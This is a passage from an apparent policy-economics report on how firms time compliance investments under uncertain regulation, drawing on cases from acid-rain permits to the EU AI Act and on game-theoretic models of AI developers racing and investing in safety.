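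| States with a renewable energy requirement | New capacity per year before (MW) | After (MW) | Increase (MW) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never repealed an electricity market law | 28 | 204 | 176 |
| Had repealed one | 45 | 108 | 63 |

States don't repeal energy policies at random, and those that do might differ in other ways that matter to investors. Fabrizio looked for differences in earlier investment trends and in the renewable energy laws themselves and found none. She also predicted repeals from features of state government, such as whether voters elect the utility regulators, and got similar results. But only eight states repealed their policies, which is a small number to learn from.

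In the 2011 figures, Fabrizio separated the demand created by a state's own law from the demand created by laws elsewhere in the region. A history of repeals almost wiped out investment in response to in-state demand but had no clear effect on investment in response to demand from elsewhere in the region. That makes sense if a wind farm can sell to buyers in neighboring states, because its income then doesn't depend on one legislature. Similarly, the owner of an AI testing laboratory or secure facility has less to fear from any one repeal if the facility meets the requirements of several countries, or of large customers as well as governments.

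Banks have hesitated in a similar way. After the 2008 financial crisis, US regulators spent years defining the "qualified mortgage", a type of home loan that gives the lender legal protection if the borrower later cannot pay. *Lending on hold* (Gissler, Oldfather and Ruffino, 2016) linked banks' uncertainty about the coming definition to a reduction in their mortgage lending before regulators settled it. As with the German firms that distrusted climate policy, the banks that felt more uncertain may have differed in other ways. The result matters mainly because it comes from outside the polluting industries, in a business where the main risk of a wrong guess is legal.

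### Why did some firms invest anyway?

When the EU began trading carbon permits in 2005, German power companies did not know how many permits later rounds would bring or what they would cost. Hoffmann, Trautmann and Hamprecht (2009), in *Regulatory Uncertainty*, studied companies that produced 80% of Germany's electricity and found that this uncertainty did not necessarily lead them to postpone investments.

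The first reason not to wait is to secure resources that give a company an advantage over its competitors, since these may be gone by the time the rule is clear. For example, a power company might take a good site or a place in a turbine maker's order book before a rival does.

Companies also invested to make better use of resources they already had. If a company owns land with a grid connection and employs engineers who know the technology, a new plant is worth more to it than to a newcomer, and the plant may be worth building under most versions of the rule.

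The remaining motive is outside pressure. Governments, investors and the public may expect a company to act on climate change, and visible investment relieves that pressure immediately, whatever happens to permit prices.

All three motives fit the theory of waiting, because each violates an assumption of the simplest models and so lowers the threshold for investing. The German companies may have reasoned the same way as the operators of the Texas coal plants, but about projects with different payoffs.

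The studies also measured different things. Hoffmann and colleagues found that companies invested while the rules were uncertain. Dorsey and Fabrizio found that firms facing more uncertainty invested less than similar firms facing less. Both findings can be true of the same company. The German case study covered only firms that faced the same European rule, so it had no firms with settled rules for comparison and cannot show how much more the Germans would have built if they had known the rules.

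*EU ETS and Investment Decisions* (Hoffmann, 2007), an earlier study of the same industry, suggests that firms held back on research and large investments in power plants. It found that carbon trading had only a limited effect on these, but was a main reason for small investments that paid for themselves quickly. Hoffmann recommended, among other things, that policy makers reduce the uncertainty. American coal plants showed a similar pattern. Those that did without scrubbers still responded to the higher permit price with cheaper, reversible measures.

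Firms facing uncertain rules seldom stop investing altogether. They keep spending on things that are small, quick to pay off or useful in any case, and put off large investments tied to one rule. An AI developer waiting for a law would probably do the same. It might add filters to its models, limit some features and hire contractors to prepare documents, while leaving a new secure site or a custom chip design until later. A government that counted only the quick measures would think the industry was preparing, even if nobody had started the work that takes years. To check whether that work had begun, it would have to ask about sites, equipment orders and staff.

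The three motives could also apply to AI developers. Security engineers and sites with enough electricity are scarce, companies that already run large data centers can secure them for less than a newcomer could, and customers ask about security before they sign. These motives are strongest for building a secure facility and hardly apply to preparing documents for one particular law, so it would not be surprising if developers delayed the documents.

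Dorsey's $124 million is a poor guide to what the same hesitation would cost in AI, because coal plant owners could buy permits if a scrubber was late. The number of permits was limited, so extra pollution in one year meant less in another year or at another plant. This kept down both the owners' costs and the harm to the public. AI developers can't buy permits to make up for late security, and a theft from one company does not make a theft from another less likely.

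## What happened to firms that prepared early and then saw the rules change?

Florida and Texas coal plant owners who waited for a court to rule ended up buying permits they could have avoided. Firms that move early instead risk the rule or the market changing after they have paid. This happened to American power companies in the 1990s, to stockbrokers in the 2010s, and recently to companies preparing for two European laws. Their losses depended largely on whether their spending was useful without the rule.

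### Scrubbers built for expensive permits

A 1990 US law on acid rain created the sulfur dioxide permits. The system began in 1995 with 263 generating units, mostly the dirtiest, and expanded to nearly all the others in 2000. Owners received some permits free and could buy more, sell spare ones or save them for later.

Anyone planning in 1992 or 1993 had to guess what a permit would cost. Montero and Ellerman (1998), in *Explaining low sulfur dioxide allowance prices*, take as their benchmark a detailed 1993 forecast by the Electric Power Research Institute, which came to $273 in 1995 dollars. Many owners then chose scrubbers. At $273 a permit, the average scrubber was just worth having:

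| Way of cutting emissions in 1995 | Tons removed (millions) | Average cost per ton | Total cost ($m) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scrubbers built for the program | 1.73 | $267 | 463 |
| Low-sulfur coal, at extra cost | 1.71 | $153 | 261 |
| Low-sulfur coal, at no extra cost | 0.43 | $0 | 0 |

Several things favored scrubbers, although coal was cheaper on average. The law gave bonus permits to plants that installed them, about 1.35 million in 1995 alone. State regulators were almost certain to let power companies charge their customers for the equipment. Scrubbers also take several years to build, and in 1993 there was hardly any market for buying permits instead. Ellerman (1998), in *Electric Utility Response to Allowances*, points out that an executive who ran out of permits would have been in more trouble than one who spent a little too much.

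The rule stayed the same, but the price of sulfur permits collapsed. Permits averaged $105 in 1995 and 1996 and fell below $70 at the lowest point. Montero and Ellerman's model reproduces almost the whole drop, from $273 to $106. About 60% of it, or $100, came from cheap low-sulfur Wyoming coal, which deregulated railroads could now carry to the Midwest at low cost. Another 27%, or $45, came from irreversible commitments. Owners who had built scrubbers or signed long coal contracts kept removing sulfur after the price fell because they could not recover most of the money. This left more permits for everyone else.

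Firms had a warning in March 1993, when the government's first permit auction cleared at $131. Most experts called that price too low and blamed the auction's design. Illinois Power took the price seriously, canceled scrubbers it had planned for two units and bought permits. Some other companies also canceled or deferred scrubbers.

Owners with scrubbers paid on average $162 more per ton than a permit cost, or about $280 million for 1995 alone. That figure overstates their mistake, because permits would have cost more if all of them had tried to buy. But even if irreversible commitments had not lowered the permit price by $45, it would have been only about $150, far below the cost of scrubbing. The lower-than-forecast permit price also shrank the subsidy meant to reward early builders when they needed it. The 1995 bonus permits would have been worth $369 million at the forecast price, but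 were worth $142 million at the actual price.

The scrubbers kept much of their usefulness. A plant with a scrubber needs few permits for each unit of electricity, so owners ran these plants harder, raising their use from 62% of capacity before the program to 79% between 1995 and 1997. Use of plants without scrubbers rose only from 56% to 60%. Owners could also save unused permits. In 1995, 24 power companies required to cut a combined 1.5 million tons cut 3.2 million. Ellerman expected the industry to have saved 10 to 12 million permits by the end of 1999, instead of the 6 million that earlier forecasts implied, which would postpone the cost of meeting the tighter limits that began in 2000. In Ellerman's judgment, this made up for only part of the overspending.

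### A retirement rule that a court struck down

In April 2015 the US Department of Labor proposed that stockbrokers who advise people on retirement savings should act as fiduciaries, putting the client's interests before their own. At the time, a recommendation only had to be suitable for the client. The rule took effect in June 2016, and firms had until April 2017 to meet its first requirements. After a change of president, the department moved that date to June 2017 and postponed the remaining requirements to 2018 and then to 2019, so firms didn't know whether the published rule would last.

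Deloitte's *The DOL Fiduciary Rule* (2017) gives the best-known figure for what they spent. The study covered 21 firms that employed 43% of American financial advisers. The firms reported spending about $595 million by 9 June 2017 and expected to spend over $200 million more by the end of the year. Of the $595 million, nearly $350 million went on people and more than $185 million on technology. The Securities Industry and Financial Markets Association (SIFMA), a trade group that opposed the rule, commissioned the study, and Deloitte did not check the firms' figures. The firms had a reason to report high costs, so the total is best read as an upper estimate.

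The uncertainty added to firms' costs, because they paid extra to stop and restart projects as the dates moved. Many of the changes they made for June 2017 were manual stopgaps that they did not think they could sustain. Other firms held back because they feared "throw-away" costs. But firms usually freeze changes to their computer systems at the end of the year, so those aiming for January 2018 were already close to the last date they could start.

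In March 2018 a federal appeals court struck the rule down. The Department of Labor said it would not pursue firms that kept following the rule's main conduct standards in good faith, but many firms soon reversed their changes. Merrill Lynch had stopped offering retirement accounts that charge commissions, which give a broker a reason to recommend more trades or costlier products. According to CFA Institute's *Fiduciary Duty Takes a Step Back* (2018), it brought them back that October, except for annuities. Fidelity stopped acting as a fiduciary when it helped smaller employers choose investments for their pension plans. *Regulation Best Interest* (2019), by the Securities and Exchange Commission, the main regulator of American stockbrokers, records that JPMorgan also restored commission accounts and that some firms brought back recruitment bonuses tied to sales targets.

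Some products designed for the rule had no other use. Fund companies had created "T shares", which paid brokers the same commission across different funds. By June 2018 the number of funds offering them had fallen from 311 to 123 as companies closed the shares, according to InvestmentNews' *The legacy of the DOL fiduciary rule* (2018).

The systems and procedures lasted better because the SEC proposed a similar rule in April 2018, a month after the court's decision, and adopted it in June 2019. The rule requires brokers to act in the best interest of ordinary investors in all their accounts. Groom Law Group's *SEC Adopts Regulation Best Interest and Related Rules* says the proposal was in many ways designed to be consistent with the guidance that the court had thrown out. A compliance strategist told InvestmentNews that firms were keeping their controls until they saw the SEC's final text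 and hoped to reuse whatever matched. The broker LPL paused a new platform for selling mutual funds until the SEC's requirements were clearer.

Deloitte's *Regulation Best Interest* (2020), another study for SIFMA, found that 20 firms had budgeted $114 million to prepare for the SEC rule. That is $5.7 million each, against $28.3 million each for the Labor Department's rule. Nobody has measured how much of the difference came from reusing earlier work. The two groups of firms differed, and the SEC rule asked for less. It also lacked the provision that had let clients sue, and fear of lawsuits had driven many of the most drastic changes in 2017.

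There is better evidence that some of the work carried over. At a hearing in September 2020, a SIFMA lawyer said firms had made fundamental changes because of the SEC rule, but acknowledged that the earlier rule had prompted some of them (InvestmentNews, *Until Reg BI enforcement starts, we'll have to take brokers' word*, 2020). More than 70% of the firms in Deloitte's 2020 study ranked record-keeping as the easiest of the SEC's requirements, which Deloitte attributed partly to systems that had matured under earlier rules. The requirement most often ranked hardest was a short summary of services, fees and conflicts of interest in a format the SEC had just devised. Reuse also had limits, since 43% of the firms that felt at least moderately confident of meeting the deadline were still working out what they had to change seven months before it.

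The Labor Department issued a new fiduciary rule in 2024, and a federal judge in Texas threw that one out too in March 2026, according to InvestmentNews' *Texas court tosses Biden-era DOL fiduciary rule, handing win to industry groups* (2026). The SEC rule remains in force. Over the decade, a firm that built for what the proposals had in common, such as records showing why a product suited a client, would have kept more of its work than one that built for the details of the Labor Department's text.

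### Sustainability reports that fewer companies have to write

The EU's Corporate Sustainability Reporting Directive requires companies to report in detail on their effects on the environment and people, and on the risks they face from climate change. Thousands of companies published their first statements in 2025, and many more were preparing theirs. In February 2025 the European Commission proposed to exempt companies with 1,000 employees or fewer and to give most companies that had not yet reported two more years. The delay became law that spring, and the narrower scope became law later.

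No figure for this law is comparable to the $595 million that brokers reported, but two surveys covered what companies did next. Both come from accounting firms that sell sustainability services and would lose business if their clients stopped. KPMG's *Companies' reaction on the Omnibus Proposal* (2025) covers 128 companies in March 2025, a month after the proposal. KPMG's client teams, not the companies, answered the questions. They reported that 12% of the companies had stopped their projects, while 22% had paused and 8% were undecided. The last two percentages may refer to all the companies or only to those that had not stopped, so between 58% and 62% were carrying on as before.

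A later PwC survey covered 496 companies. Roughly 40% of those planning to comply meant to use the two-year delay, and a similar share meant to keep to the original timetable even if the law no longer required it, according to Sustainability Online's *Many firms deriving added-value from sustainability reporting, despite CSRD recalibration*. The share planning to delay is somewhat higher than the 31% to 34% in KPMG's survey who were stopping or pausing. One reason may be that the delay was by then law, so using it carried no legal risk. In March, some companies in KPMG's survey had carried on partly because they doubted that every country would adopt the delay in time.

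The companies that continued mostly gave reasons that had little to do with the directive. Investors and customers wanted the information, and companies needed it to raise money. KPMG's teams described much of the remaining work as "no-regret", including carbon accounting, climate risk studies and internal controls. Even among the 23 companies that the proposal would exempt, about two-thirds expected to keep reporting voluntarily. In PwC's survey, more than two-thirds of the firms that had already reported said they had gained significant or moderate value beyond compliance.

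Companies that have just paid for a report are unlikely to say it was worthless, and PwC's clients have a similar interest in saying the work was worthwhile. KPMG's sample also leaned toward companies that were willing to report. Of its 128 companies, 80 had already reported on sustainability, and about 64% of those had done so before any law required it. A smaller company that started only because of the directive, with no investors asking for the data, probably lost a much larger share of what it spent.

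### The AI Act's high-risk duties

The EU's AI Act became law in August 2024. Its requirements for most high-risk systems were due to start on 2 August 2026, and those for AI inside regulated products such as medical devices a year later. Companies had the text of the law two years ahead, but not the technical standards that would turn it into tests and procedures.

A company that follows those standards can presume that it complies with the Act. Without them, it has to decide for itself what the Act means by, for example, an appropriate level of accuracy, and a regulator may disagree. The European standards bodies were supposed to finish in 2025 but fell behind. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing the duties, arguing that companies could not reasonably comply before the standards and supporting guidance existed.

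The postponement became law on 27 July 2026, six days before the first duties were due. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026) gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, 16 and 12 months later than the old ones. When the postponement became law, a company that wanted to be certain of meeting the August 2026 date would already have done nearly all the work.

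The argument for the delay, as for waiting in general, is that information was on its way and work done before it arrived might need redoing. Critics, including digital rights groups, objected that people rejected by software for a job or a loan would go without the Act's protection for longer. A later date also exempts more systems, because the Act covers a high-risk system already on the market only if its design later changes significantly. A company can therefore avoid most of the duties by launching a product before December 2027 and making no significant changes to its design. Critics also argued that companies had had two years to prepare, and that moving the date penalized those that had used the time.

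Evidence on that last point is thinner than for the brokers, since no comparable study gives a total for what companies had spent on the high-risk duties. What the duties ask for gives some idea of what a prepared company would keep:

| Work for the AI Act | Other uses | Likely to keep its value? |
|---|---|---|
| Tests of accuracy, robustness and security | Customers' questions, product quality, other countries' rules | Mostly, though tests go out of date with the product |
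| Automatic logs of what the system does | Finding faults, investigating incidents | Yes |
| Records of the training data | Privacy and copyright questions | Partly |
| Procedures for human oversight and managing risk | Insurance, customers' contracts | Mostly |
| Declaration of conformity, registration in the EU database | None | No, until the duties apply |

These grades are judgments, but their order is based on what happened to the brokers, whose records and controls lasted longer than the products they had designed for one rule.

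The size of the loss depends on how much a company has to redo. Suppose a document file costs $1 million. One company finishes it for August 2026, and another waits and pays for it in December 2027. At a 10% interest rate, the second company saves $119,000 simply by paying 16 months later. If the new standards make the first company rewrite part of its file, the gap grows:

| Share of the file that needs redoing | Cost of having prepared on time ($, in August 2026 money) |
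|---|---|
| None | 119,000 |
| 10% | 207,000 |
| 30% | 383,000 |
| 60% | 648,000 |

A company that prepares early loses less if the rule is postponed than if it is canceled, as long as most of its work fits the final version. If the rule were canceled, the company would lose the full $1 million, minus the value of any work it could use elsewhere.

### What kept its value?

When a rule changed, firms mostly lost the benefit of what they had spent on complying with it, except where they could use the same work elsewhere. Even then, whether the work was worth keeping also depended on what it cost to run.

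Once built, a scrubber was cheap to run and saved its owner permits, so power companies kept using their scrubbers even after they had reason to regret buying them. The companies and their customers lost money, but the public kept the cleaner air. Merrill Lynch's ban on commission accounts needed little equipment, but the company gave up sales for as long as the ban lasted. When the legal reason for the ban disappeared, the company could end it with an announcement. The brokers kept their compliance systems but withdrew some of the protection those systems had supported.

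This distinction matters for AI safeguards because most of them combine something built with a practice that burdens the developer every day. A developer that builds a hardened facility for a law that later fails will probably keep the building, but it may not keep strict limits on which engineers can access the model weights, since these slow its research. A testing team may also survive while the company drops its promise to hold back a model until the team has finished. A government that wants safeguards to outlast a change in the law should therefore check the daily practices, which are easier to abandon than what was built.

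Whether early work can be reused also depends on whether anyone besides the original regulator wants it. Brokers could carry their procedures over because a second regulator wrote a similar rule within a few months, and many European companies kept reporting because investors asked them to. For AI, similar demand could come from customers who require proof of security or foreign regulators who accept the same tests. The risk of theft is a steadier reason to maintain secure storage than any of these. Of the three examples, the document file has the weakest outside demand, so a company has the best reason to finish it late.

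Even reusable investments can cost more than necessary. The scrubbers were useful for decades but cost their owners more than the alternatives. Owners who used low-sulfur coal on short contracts met the same limits and could change their approach when prices fell. A safeguard useful under any rule may still be the wrong size, or more expensive than one a company could buy a year later.

### When delay rewards the unprepared

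In every case, some companies did better because they had not prepared. Ellerman notes that power companies with no irreversible commitments were pleasantly surprised by lower costs than they had expected. Part of that saving came from their rivals' scrubbers, which were among the irreversible commitments that together lowered the price by $45. Brokers that waited in 2017 avoided spending money on a rule that disappeared nine months later. Companies that had done nothing about the AI Act's high-risk duties got another 16 months to comply.

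Companies that waited gained for different reasons. Permit prices fell mainly because coal was cheap, and a court struck down the fiduciary rule on legal grounds. Companies that had guessed right gained from their judgment, as is normal when waiting turns out well. But when legislators postpone a rule because companies aren't ready for it, the companies' failure to prepare helps cause the delay that makes preparation unnecessary. Economists call this moral hazard, which means taking less care when someone else will bear the consequences.

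The AI Act falls between the two. The standards bodies were responsible for the missing standards, and a company could not have written them by itself. But the Act also required work that did not depend on the standards, such as keeping logs and recording where training data came from, and the delay postponed that work too. A narrower delay could have covered only the duties that needed the standards.

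In the same example, a delay can also affect whether a company prepares for the next deadline. Suppose the company expects to redo 30% of its file if legislators delay the rule, so that preparing on time wastes $383,000. If the date holds and the company is not ready, it loses $500,000 in sales and fines. It should prepare only if it thinks the chance of a delay is below 57%, since 500/(500 + 383) is 0.57. One delay may raise its estimate for the next deadline above that figure. If many companies reason this way, few will be ready, and legislators will again face pressure to postpone.

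Governments can reduce this problem without refusing every delay. The acid rain program let companies save unused permits, so those that had cut emissions too much too early still got some benefit. A law that postpones AI duties could similarly accept the files companies had already finished until they next made a significant change to the product. In the example, the company would then lose only the $119,000 in interest, and preparing early would be worthwhile if the chance of a delay was below 81%. However, some systems would stay on the market with files that fell short of the new standards. That may be acceptable for documentation, but less so for safety tests.

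Larger penalties for missing a deadline would also make preparation more attractive, but only if companies expect governments to impose them. Delaying a rule doesn't delay the danger it addresses. A developer that has learned to expect delays from legislators may leave its weights poorly protected for another year, and they could be stolen before the standards take effect.

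## How do rivals and regulators change the timing?

Companies can influence a rule by how early they prepare for it. Legislators may postpone a rule because few companies are ready, while early preparation can make a strict rule look feasible. A company that waits may also lose a customer, a site or a whole market to rivals. DuPont's handling of ozone-damaging chemicals shows both effects.

### DuPont and the substitutes for CFCs

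In the mid-1970s DuPont owned nearly a quarter of the world's capacity to make chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), the chemicals in refrigerators, aerosol sprays and foam. In 1974 two chemists suggested that CFCs destroy the ozone layer, which shields the earth from ultraviolet light. DuPont promised to stop making CFCs if credible research showed a significant threat, and it began looking for substitutes. It published its findings in 1980. *There's Money in the Air* (Maxwell and Briscoe, 1997) reports that all the candidates proved too toxic or too costly.

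Then regulation became less likely. Reports in 1982 and 1983 put expected ozone loss at 2–4%, down from 10–15%, and the Reagan administration had little interest in new limits. DuPont stopped funding its research into alternatives to CFCs. Customers would not pay more for an alternative while CFCs were legal, so the argument for waiting could justify the decision.

British scientists discovered the Antarctic ozone hole in 1985. A year later DuPont's scientists concluded that growing CFC production would cause significant ozone loss, and in September 1986 the company supported an international limit. In its statement, DuPont estimated that substitutes could reach the market in volume in roughly five years if governments provided the incentives. Those years would cover toxicity tests, new factories and changes to the equipment that used the chemicals.

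The Montreal Protocol, signed in September 1987, required countries to halve CFC production by 2000. In March 1988 DuPont announced that it would stop making CFCs. Substitutes for the main uses were still at least five years away, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Phase-Out of CFCs Poses Challenge to Chemical Industry*, so the estimate had not shrunk in 18 months. Partway through a two-year test, one promising solvent had turned out to be highly toxic to laboratory animals.

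If DuPont had kept working at the five-year pace from 1981, it might have had substitutes by 1986. That is the upper limit on what was lost by stopping, because refrigerator makers had no reason to redesign their products for a more expensive chemical. But DuPont could have run the toxicity tests without customers. Most of the harm from the lost years fell on people outside the company, because CFCs stay in the atmosphere for a very long time.

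Accounts differ on how much progress DuPont had made on CFC substitutes before the treaty. Dialogue Earth points out that the company identified HFC-134a, later the leading substitute, in 1976 and patented a way to make it in 1980. Ted Parson, who wrote a history of the ozone negotiations, argues in comments on the blog page *Lost in ozone again* (2011) that the advances that proved substitutes workable came after governments had decided to cut CFCs by half. Roger Pielke Jr. disputes this on the same page.

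The patent record supports Parson. Dugoua (2021), in *Induced Innovation and International Environmental Agreements*, compared CFC substitutes with molecules that had similar uses but were unrelated to ozone, and found that patents on the substitutes increased after the treaty. The published version, Dugoua (2025), argues that the treaty itself increased research. Both accounts can be right, because finding a compound is a small part of the work. In 1988, twelve years after DuPont identified HFC-134a, the compound still had to pass its safety tests.

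### Why did DuPont change sides?

DuPont's officials credited the science for the company's 1988 decision. One told Congress that nobody had discussed in the week of the decision how it would affect the company's finances.

Maxwell and Briscoe give more weight to profit. CFCs had become a cheap commodity with thin margins. The substitutes would sell for five to ten times as much, and few rivals could build the complicated factories needed to make them. But there would be no market for the substitutes until governments restricted CFCs. DuPont expected to lead that market because of its research skills and the limited progress it had already made.

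*Du Pont*, a hostile account of the company, describes its strategy as one of denial, delay and domination. It quotes Mostafa Tolba, the former head of the UN Environment Programme, who thought chemical companies backed the treaty because their patents on CFCs had run out. DuPont officials told Maxwell and Briscoe that patents had played no part.

Some European producers suspected a secret breakthrough. Grist (2011) rejects this and traces it to a 1993 paper based on interviews at ICI, a British rival. The 1988 newspaper report also counts against it, because a company with a finished substitute would not have been five years from selling one.

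DuPont could gain from a limit on CFCs even without a substitute, because scarcity would raise their price. The Christian Science Monitor's *Industry scrambles to find ozone-safe CFC substitutes* reported a US government projection that the five American producers would make about $7 billion from the treaty and the resulting shortages.

These motives are compatible, and nobody can now separate them. It is clearer that the early research changed what DuPont wanted from governments. In 1980 the company helped organize the industry's resistance to new rules. By 1986 it knew roughly what the substitutes were, how long they would take and who could make them, so it could see a rule as an opportunity. Maxwell and Briscoe call such alliances with environmentalists coalitions of "the green and the greedy".

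DuPont had preferred a transition of 20 to 30 years, but the United States then moved its own deadline to the end of 1995, and Congress taxed the windfall profits. Electronics makers, DuPont's most profitable remaining CFC customers, switched to cleaning with water or stopped cleaning instead of waiting for a substitute.

### Preparing in order to shape the rule

An AI developer could have a similar reason to build early. In the example of the $100 million facility, waiting for the vote is worth $72.7 million. Building today is worth more than that if a working facility would persuade enough legislators to raise the rule's chance of passing from 50% to above 73%.

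Early investment can also weaken a rule. Lutz, Lyon and John Maxwell (2000), in *Quality Leadership When Regulatory Standards Are Forthcoming*, modeled a leading firm that commits to a level of quality before the regulator sets a minimum. In the model, the regulator then sets a lower minimum, and society is worse off.

A developer that builds early can lead a regulator to accept weaker security. Suppose basic security costs the developer $40 million and prevents $100 million of harm, while strict security costs $80 million and prevents $150 million. If nothing has been built, the regulator requires strict security because its net benefit is $70 million, compared with $60 million for basic security. But if the developer has already built a basic facility and making it strict would cost another $60 million, the regulator accepts the basic version because the upgrade would prevent only $50 million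 more harm. Compared with building strict security from the start, the developer saves $40 million and society loses $10 million in net benefit.

When a developer recommends a standard, the government should ask what safety infrastructure that developer has already built. A developer that is ahead may want a rule its rivals cannot meet, and one that has built cheaply may want a rule that requires no more than it already has.

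### How a rival shortens the wait

The standard model of waiting has only one investor, who should wait to build a facility that costs $100 million until it is worth $200 million. If a rival could build the same facility and the first to open would get every customer, the value of waiting would disappear. Each developer would try to build slightly before the other, until one of them built as soon as the facility was worth $100 million.

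The second to build usually benefits too. *Can Greater Uncertainty Hasten Investment?* (Mason and Weeds, 2003) models two investors, each of whom can go first or second. In the model, the first investment happens when the two positions are equally valuable, because if going first were worth more, someone would already have invested.

Suppose the rival's arrival would halve the first developer's profits and give the rival the other half. The first facility then opens when it would be worth $133 million to a sole owner. At that point, each developer's position is worth $11.1 million, a quarter of the $44.4 million option that a developer with no rival would hold.

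The table applies their model to several levels of uncertainty, with the interest rate and the yearly payoff both at 4%. In the last column, the rival's arrival raises the first developer's profits by half, perhaps because banks become more willing to use AI once two companies can host it securely. The rival earns half what a sole owner would.

| Yearly variation in value | Trigger with no rival ($m) | Trigger if the rival halves profits ($m) | Trigger if the rival raises profits by half ($m) |
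|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 142 | 107 | 97.3 |
| 20% | 200 | 133 | 94.4 |
| 30% | 276 | 174 | 93.8 |

A rival lowers the investment trigger in every row. In most of the table, more uncertainty still delays the first investment, but in the last column it brings that investment forward. There, the first developer holds something like an option on the rival's arrival, and uncertainty makes options more valuable. The effect is small in this table, though Mason and Weeds argue that it occurs at plausible parameter values and can matter in practice.

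Rivalry speeds up a safeguard only when a company benefits from having it first. If the benefit instead goes to the first company with a more capable model, fear of falling behind draws money and engineers away from safeguards.

### When rivals share the catastrophe

In a 2002 model by Weeds, two rival firms with very uncertain research projects may both delay because neither wants to start a race. Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, argues that the race for artificial general intelligence (AGI) rules out such restraint, however bad the possible catastrophe.

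Two rivals, such as the United States and China, can each deploy AGI. The first to do so is the leader and the other is the follower. Their payoffs are:

leader: (1 − S) × π × V − (1 − π) × D − I

follower: S × π × V − (1 − π) × D

- V is the value of AGI that works as intended.
- S is the follower's share of that value.
- π is the chance that the AGI is safe, which rises with the time spent on safety research.
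- D is what a catastrophe would cost each rival.
- I is the cost of deployment.

In an invented example, V is $1,000 billion, D is $5,000 billion, I is $100 billion, π is 80% and S is zero. The leader expects to lose $300 billion (800 − 1,000 − 100). The follower expects to lose $1,000 billion, because the catastrophe strikes both, so leading is better by $700 billion. If the catastrophe were ten times as costly, the leader would expect to lose $9,300 billion and the follower $10,000 billion. The difference would still be $700 billion, because the expected cost of catastrophe is the same in both payoffs and cancels out.

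With these numbers, a rival will deploy as soon as AGI is worth $125 billion. Deployment becomes worthwhile for the leader only at $1,375 billion, and for the two rivals together only at $2,625 billion. Tan calls the gap between the first two figures the "suicide region". A larger catastrophe widens this gap because it raises the value at which deployment is worthwhile but not the value at which rivals deploy.

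Tan's result depends heavily on S, since winning is worth less when the loser gets a share:

| Follower's share of the value | Value of AGI at which a rival deploys ($bn) |
|---|---|
| 0% | 125 |
| 25% | 250 |
| 45% | 1,250 |
| 47.6% | 2,625 |
| 50% | never |

Tan assumes a share near zero, reasoning that the first country to have AGI would dominate the other in every field. The model does not test this forecast.

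The cancellation also depends on somebody deploying regardless of what the first rival decides. Tan assumes by default that the opponent will accelerate. If holding back led the opponent to hold back too, the first rival would be choosing between losing 300 and losing nothing, and the size of the catastrophe would matter again.

*Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that advance a technology until they choose to stop, where a disaster would end both firms' profits. If the risk is high enough, each firm wants to stop as long as the other does. When the firms see each other's decisions immediately, the race ends at a definite point, because a firm that stops knows its rival will see it and stop too. They may race until disaster strikes if news travels slowly enough, or if each suspects that the other would never stop.

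Better information does not always help firms stop early. At moderate levels of trust, somewhat faster detection can make each firm wait to see its rival stop first, so early stopping breaks down. Early stopping works again only when detection becomes even faster.

Their later paper, *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), models two firms that can pause and resume while safety research advances at a steady rate. When the risk of disaster is low, both firms race. At intermediate risk, either racing or pacing can last, and at high risk only pacing can. Faster safety progress favors pacing, but pacing is harder to sustain when firms can hide their internal models for a time.

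This contradicts Tan's claim that the size of the risk is irrelevant. Fudenberg and Koh's firms can respond to each other for as long as the race lasts, while Tan's rivals each make a single final choice, so the two results may apply to different stages. Developers' public statements are consistent with firms being willing to stop together, though such statements are easy to make. At Davos in January 2026, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said he thought he would support a pause if every competitor joined, and Dario Amodei of Anthropic agreed but called an enforceable agreement very hard.

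If Fudenberg and Koh are right, systems that reveal what rivals have built are worth having before the risk is high, because firms need them to slow down together. Tan also favors verification, but expects a lagging rival to rush out an unsafe system if it sees that the leader is close to deployment.

Tan proposes sharing the prize and making the leader liable. A developer would deposit money before deployment and lose it if it deployed without an independent safety certificate. The penalty that fully corrects the incentive is twice the cost of the catastrophe to one rival, or $10 trillion in the example, which no company could deposit. Tan argues that smaller deposits would still help. A deposit of any size would require people who can certify a system, and a government would have to train them before the race ended.

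### Who pays for safety?

Companies that build products on another developer's AI model depend on that developer for part of their products' safety. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models a developer that sells access to several competing firms, such as travel agencies with booking chatbots. When a chatbot gives a customer bad legal advice, the agency bears the cost.

An agency that makes its chatbot safer lowers its own costs and takes business from its rivals. All the agencies do this, so together they spend more on safety than would maximize the industry's profits. The developer's safety work helps every agency at once, but the developer receives only part of the gain through the fees it negotiates, so it may spend too little. A minimum safety standard for the agencies or the developer raises spending, although a strict one could slow adoption or drive the developer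 out of the market.

Tsoy's model covers everyday errors that more training data can reduce. It leaves out catastrophes, so it gives no reason to expect the market to pay for protection against the theft of model weights.

A weak rule can make products less safe, according to *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025). In the paper's model, a general developer does some safety work, then a specialist adapts the AI system for a particular use and does more. Suppose each unit of safety in the final product brings in 4 of revenue, which the two split equally, and adding x units costs x². With no rule, each adds one unit.

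Now suppose the regulator requires the specialist to reach 1.8, when the product already reaches 2. The rule can lower that level, because the developer now knows that the specialist must reach 1.8 whatever the developer provides. If the developer does nothing, it saves 1 in costs and loses only 0.4 in revenue.

| Minimum for the developer | Minimum for the final product | Safety the developer adds | Final safety | Developer's profit | Specialist's profit |
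|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | none | 1 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| none | 1.8 | 0 | 1.8 | 3.6 | 0.36 |
| 1 | 1.8 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| 1.5 | 3 | 1.5 | 3 | 3.75 | 3.75 |

In the last row, a strict rule on both companies makes the product safer and both companies richer. Each receives only half the revenue from its own safety work, so without a rule both do too little. With the rule, each can count on the other to do its part.

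Tsoy finds no backfiring, and attributes the difference to Laufer and colleagues treating costs more simply and leaving out competition between specialists. Nobody has yet tested either model on real companies. Backfiring also requires a specialist that can make up for what the developer left undone, which is not possible for some dangers. A travel agency, for example, cannot protect the developer's weights. A government considering starting with a light rule for the companies that use AI might therefore do better to wait until it can also cover the developers.

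### When should a government commit itself?

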